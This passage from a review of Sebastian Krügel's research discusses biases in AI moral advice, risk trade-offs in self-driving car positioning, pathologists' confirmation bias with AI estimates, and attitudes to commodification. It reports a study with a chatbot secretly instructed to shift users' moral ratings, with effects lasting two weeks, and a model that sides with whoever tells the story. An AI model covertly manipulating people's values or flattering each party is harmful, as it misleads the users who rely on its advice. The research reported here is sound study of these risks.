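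Some of the variation in AI moral advice follows a pattern. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models favoured inaction over action and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A user could therefore get a different recommendation by asking whether to stay silent instead of whether to speak up.

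Greater consistency would not necessarily make the advice better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model had scored itself. Its advice became more direct, with indirect answers falling from 25.5 to 6.2 percent. But given the same conflict from each party's side, the model still sided with the person telling the story in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before training. Two people in the same quarrel could each ask such a model and be told they were right. Krügel and colleagues treat consistency as a minimum requirement for a moral adviser, but they tested it by rewording a question, which would not have detected this failure.

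Their experiments measured judgments only once, immediately after the advice. In the military field study *Robots in the moral loop*, people often went back towards their first preference when they heard an alternative. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a longer-lasting effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In that study, 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The average rating for acts they had first rated as very immoral fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. The average for acts with low initial ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison.

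Unlike ChatGPT in 2022, this chatbot was trying to persuade. It also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. Their comparison acts alone cannot rule it out, because the ratings of those acts started at about 5.4, close to the middle, and had little room to drift. A larger study that also pushed some ratings away from the middle would be more convincing.

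## Hohenheim and work beyond moral advice, 2024 to 2026

Alongside the ChatGPT experiments, Krügel was working towards a second doctorate, in the ethics of AI, with a dissertation on self-driving cars. He submitted the dissertation to the Technical University of Munich in July 2024, and the university accepted it that November. Uhl supervised it, co-wrote all three of its papers and was one of the two examiners.

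In 2025 Krügel moved from Ingolstadt to the University of Hohenheim, where he is a senior research associate at Uhl's chair. He returned to Giessen, where he had worked until 2020, for his habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification that grants the right to teach a subject at a university and qualifies its holder for a professorship. He completed it in economics on 11 February 2026, according to the University of Hohenheim's *Current affairs*. In June 2026 the university's *Chair of Economic and Social Ethics* page still listed him as a project employee.

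On his staff page at the University of Hohenheim, Krügel writes that his research focuses "not only on the risks, but also on the potential of AI". The experiments on moral advice were mostly about risks. The work on cars fits the description better, because it starts from the idea that a machine might be better than a human driver at deciding, deliberately and in advance, how to distribute danger on the road. These studies measure what people want from the technology, though, and don't test whether it delivers that.

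### Probability and severity

Most research on the ethics of self-driving cars had focused on whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. In his dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) argues that philosophers and engineers were talking past each other. Philosophers discussed who should be harmed in a crash, while engineers tried to prevent crashes and considered such dilemmas too rare to matter. Some philosophers also doubted that the dilemmas make sense, since a car with enough control to choose its victim can probably avoid the crash.

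Krügel turns to ordinary driving instead. A car that keeps well away from a cycle lane drives closer to oncoming traffic, which lowers the risk to the cyclist but raises it for people in other cars. This trade-off arises all the time, and the car cannot avoid it by braking.

In a hypothetical example, an empty self-driving car travels between a car with one occupant and a car with five, and hitting either car kills everyone in it. The table gives invented figures for collisions and deaths per million trips.

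| Position of the self-driving car | Collisions with the one-person car | Collisions with the five-person car | All collisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Closer to the one-person car | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Closer still | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 5.25 |

A car that minimises the probability of an accident stays in the middle. A car that also weighs severity moves towards the lone driver, because this reduces deaths by a quarter even though collisions rise by a quarter. If it moves too far, collisions become so frequent that deaths rise again. Weighing severity also doubles the lone driver's risk and raises the collision risk for anyone riding in the self-driving car from 2 to 2.5 in a million.

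Krügel points out that many countries already make this trade by replacing intersections with roundabouts, which have more accidents but fewer serious ones because traffic is slower.

Google has described a similar calculation for cars in a patent, which the transportation researcher Noah Goodall discusses in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). In one example, hitting a pedestrian has a penalty of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, while being hit by a large truck has a penalty of 5,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent. Multiplying penalty by probability gives 1 for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the truck, so the pedestrian accident counts for more although it is ten times less likely. The result depends on the penalties, which somebody has to set.

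### What people chose

Krügel and Uhl first checked whether people judge risks differently from certain deaths, as critics of the trolley problem had suspected. They showed 1,011 US residents versions of the switch dilemma. When the five people on the track were sure to die, 92 percent of participants wanted to divert the trolley towards the single person, compared with 91 percent when the five had a 1 percent chance of escaping. Support fell gradually as the chance of escape grew, but 49 percent still wanted to divert the trolley when that chance was 80 percent.

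That even split is roughly what one would expect from people who multiply probability by severity. Five people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying amount to one expected death, the same as the single person on the other track. The pattern was almost the same when a self-driving car endangered road workers and the risk never exceeded 1 percent.

In the next study, a representative online sample of 1,807 people in Germany saw a picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant moved the car sideways to where they thought it should drive. Red bars showed how the risk of hitting each road user changed, and the middle position had the lowest total risk. The researchers varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, sometimes replaced one car with a cyclist, and told some participants that they were in the yellow car.

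On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they were passengers and the move raised their own risk. In a follow-up, 92 percent of 108 participants correctly identified the middle as the safest position for the yellow car, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the result.

In the international study, almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultural backgrounds answered this question. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, report that the vast majority in every country took the severity of an accident into account rather than simply minimising its probability. The balance between the two hardly differed from country to country. In the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about unavoidable crashes, by contrast, the preference for sparing the young, for example, was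 weaker in one group of countries than in another.

In all eight countries, cyclists received no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. In the German study, where every collision was equally fatal, they had received slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.088). The abstract of the international study gives no figures for individual countries, so the authors' phrase "strikingly similar" could cover modest differences.

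Krügel and Uhl also conclude that the "social dilemma" of self-driving cars disappears in everyday traffic. The term comes from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians but did not want to buy one. Krügel and Uhl's conclusion seems too strong. Their German participants said only where a car ought to drive, whereas the conflict in 2016 appeared when people thought about buying one. It is also easy to accept a tiny imaginary risk. Krügel and Uhl have proposed a stricter test, in which participants lose real money whenever "their" car has a collision.

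### What agreement can justify

Krügel argues that the public should be consulted because ordinary people take part in traffic and bear its risks. Following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, he adds that engineers can calculate the size of a risk, but that this does not qualify them to decide whether it is acceptable. That is right, but it does not show that a survey can decide this. Respondents may share a prejudice, and a survey records what they prefer without testing their reasons. Most have also never used a self-driving car and may change their minds once they have. Krügel sets out these objections in the dissertation, but he uses his experiments to answer a different one, that trolley problems ignore risk.

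Someone who usually drives alone, like the lone driver in the table, would face extra risk on trip after trip, and a majority's approval is not that person's consent. Krügel and Uhl have suggested that an algorithm trained on the judgments of a representative sample could be seen as implementing collective agreement. But people in a representative sample disagree, and averaging their answers does not make them agree. Koopman and Widen, who write about the safety of automated vehicles, argue that designers must avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, even when the overall balance of risk is good.

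Respondents may also agree on a principle without agreeing on how to apply it. If one person moves the yellow car slightly towards the lone driver and another moves it much further, both reject the middle position, but they want different software. Programmers need a specific number, and they can't take it from the average position in a drawing where every crash is fatal, because real roads also involve injuries and uncertain sensors.

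The surveys are better at challenging assumptions. Engineers who program a car only to avoid collisions can no longer assume the public wants this, and governments have less reason to think that cultural differences rule out common rules. UN and EU rules define safety as the absence of "unreasonable" risk, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) explains. That definition already leaves room for survey evidence, because what people consider reasonable is at least relevant to whether a risk is unreasonable.

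There is also some evidence that the trade is technically worthwhile. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planning program that counted everyone's risk lowered the risk to other road users by 8 to 22 percent compared with one that counted only the risk to its own car, while slightly raising the risk to its own car. As in the table, consideration for others had a limit. A purely altruistic program produced the worst total because it put so much risk on its own car.

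Krügel's third vehicle study is more directly relevant to regulators. With Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, he asked 1,138 US residents about cars that stop after a collision, call the police and record what happened. Participants judged a manoeuvre more favourably if the car would do this afterwards, although the victims died in either case. Most believed that self-driving cars could already do it, but many of these cars could not reliably detect that they had hit someone, and the rules did not require it.

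Two years after the study appeared in 2021, a driverless taxi from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her several metres as it drove to the side of the road. The survey had found a gap between what people assumed and what the cars could do, and participants said they would pay to close it. This finding did not depend on settling a moral dispute.

### Pathologists and their second opinion

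Questions about medical images have right answers, unlike trolley dilemmas, so researchers can check whether someone who follows an AI's advice is wrong. Krügel and 26 co-authors reported an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, recruited 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each judged 20 images alone and then again two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit and blurred when the time had nearly run out.

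The researchers looked for confirmation bias, here a tendency to accept a wrong estimate from the AI because it resembles one's own wrong estimate. Among answers that were wrong in the same direction as the AI, each extra 10 points between the AI's figure and the expert's first estimate was associated with about 6 extra points between the AI's figure and the final answer (a coefficient of 0.61). This alone does not show bias, because a person who always moved 39 percent of the way towards the AI's figure, whatever it was, would produce the same coefficient.

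The researchers recognised this and compared how much weight the experts gave to each estimate. When the AI's estimate was more than 15 points away from the experts' first estimate, the experts gave their own a weight of 0.47 and the AI's 0.43. When the two estimates were closer and wrong in the same direction, they gave their own 0.25 and the AI's 0.60. They were also more confident in the second case, at 3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale.

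This is better evidence, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers kept only the close cases in which the expert erred in the same direction as the AI, which removed some cases where an expert had resisted the AI's error. They did not filter the distant cases this way. It is also hard to separate the influence of two nearly identical estimates, and experts who know that the AI is often wrong have a good reason to trust it less when its estimate is far from their own. Agreement is risky because it can feel like independent confirmation even when both estimates share an error.

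Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make the bias worse, but the coefficient was 0.56 with the timer and 0.65 without it. They report no test of whether these figures differ. They did find that experts relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 (p = 0.005). If an expert's first estimate is 40 percent and the AI's is 60, that increase raises the final answer from 49.8 to 51. Part of this small increase may be noise, because hurried estimates probably also vary more from one occasion to the next, and the measure counts any such change as movement.

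The study is useful to the debate about the human in the loop because its participants were specialists doing a familiar task, most with more than 15 years of experience. They did not follow the AI blindly, but a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the machine will miss them, however independent the reviewer feels. The study focuses on AI's risks, although the authors also cite earlier work in which AI assistance made pathologists more accurate and more consistent with one another.

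The AI in this experiment showed example cells to explain its estimate, and the authors note that such explanations can increase trust. Krügel has since studied trust more directly. He co-wrote *Context-Dependency of Trust in AI-based Systems* (2025) with Richter and Uhl, and bidt lists him as a co-author of a 2026 conference paper, *Context-dependent Effects of Explanations on Multiple Layers of Trust*.

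### Moral objections to markets

In *The Folk Ethics of Commodification* (2025), a study unrelated to AI, Krügel, Uhl and the economic ethicist Ingo Pies examined what the public thinks about turning things into goods for sale. Philosophers have long argued over whether some things, such as human organs, should be kept off the market. According to the University of Hohenheim, respondents strongly disliked commodification in specific contexts, but disliked it less if they had first considered whether it is legitimate in general.

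The authors interpret this as an effect of reflecting on general principles. It could also be a wish to appear consistent, since a person who has just accepted markets in general may find it awkward to reject the next example. If reflection changed people's minds, the result supports an assumption behind ethical literacy, the remedy Krügel and his co-authors proposed after the second ChatGPT experiment, that thinking about principles in advance affects later judgments. But if the order of the questions changed the answers, the respondents' convictions were about as easy to sway as those of people who had read a chatbot's advice.
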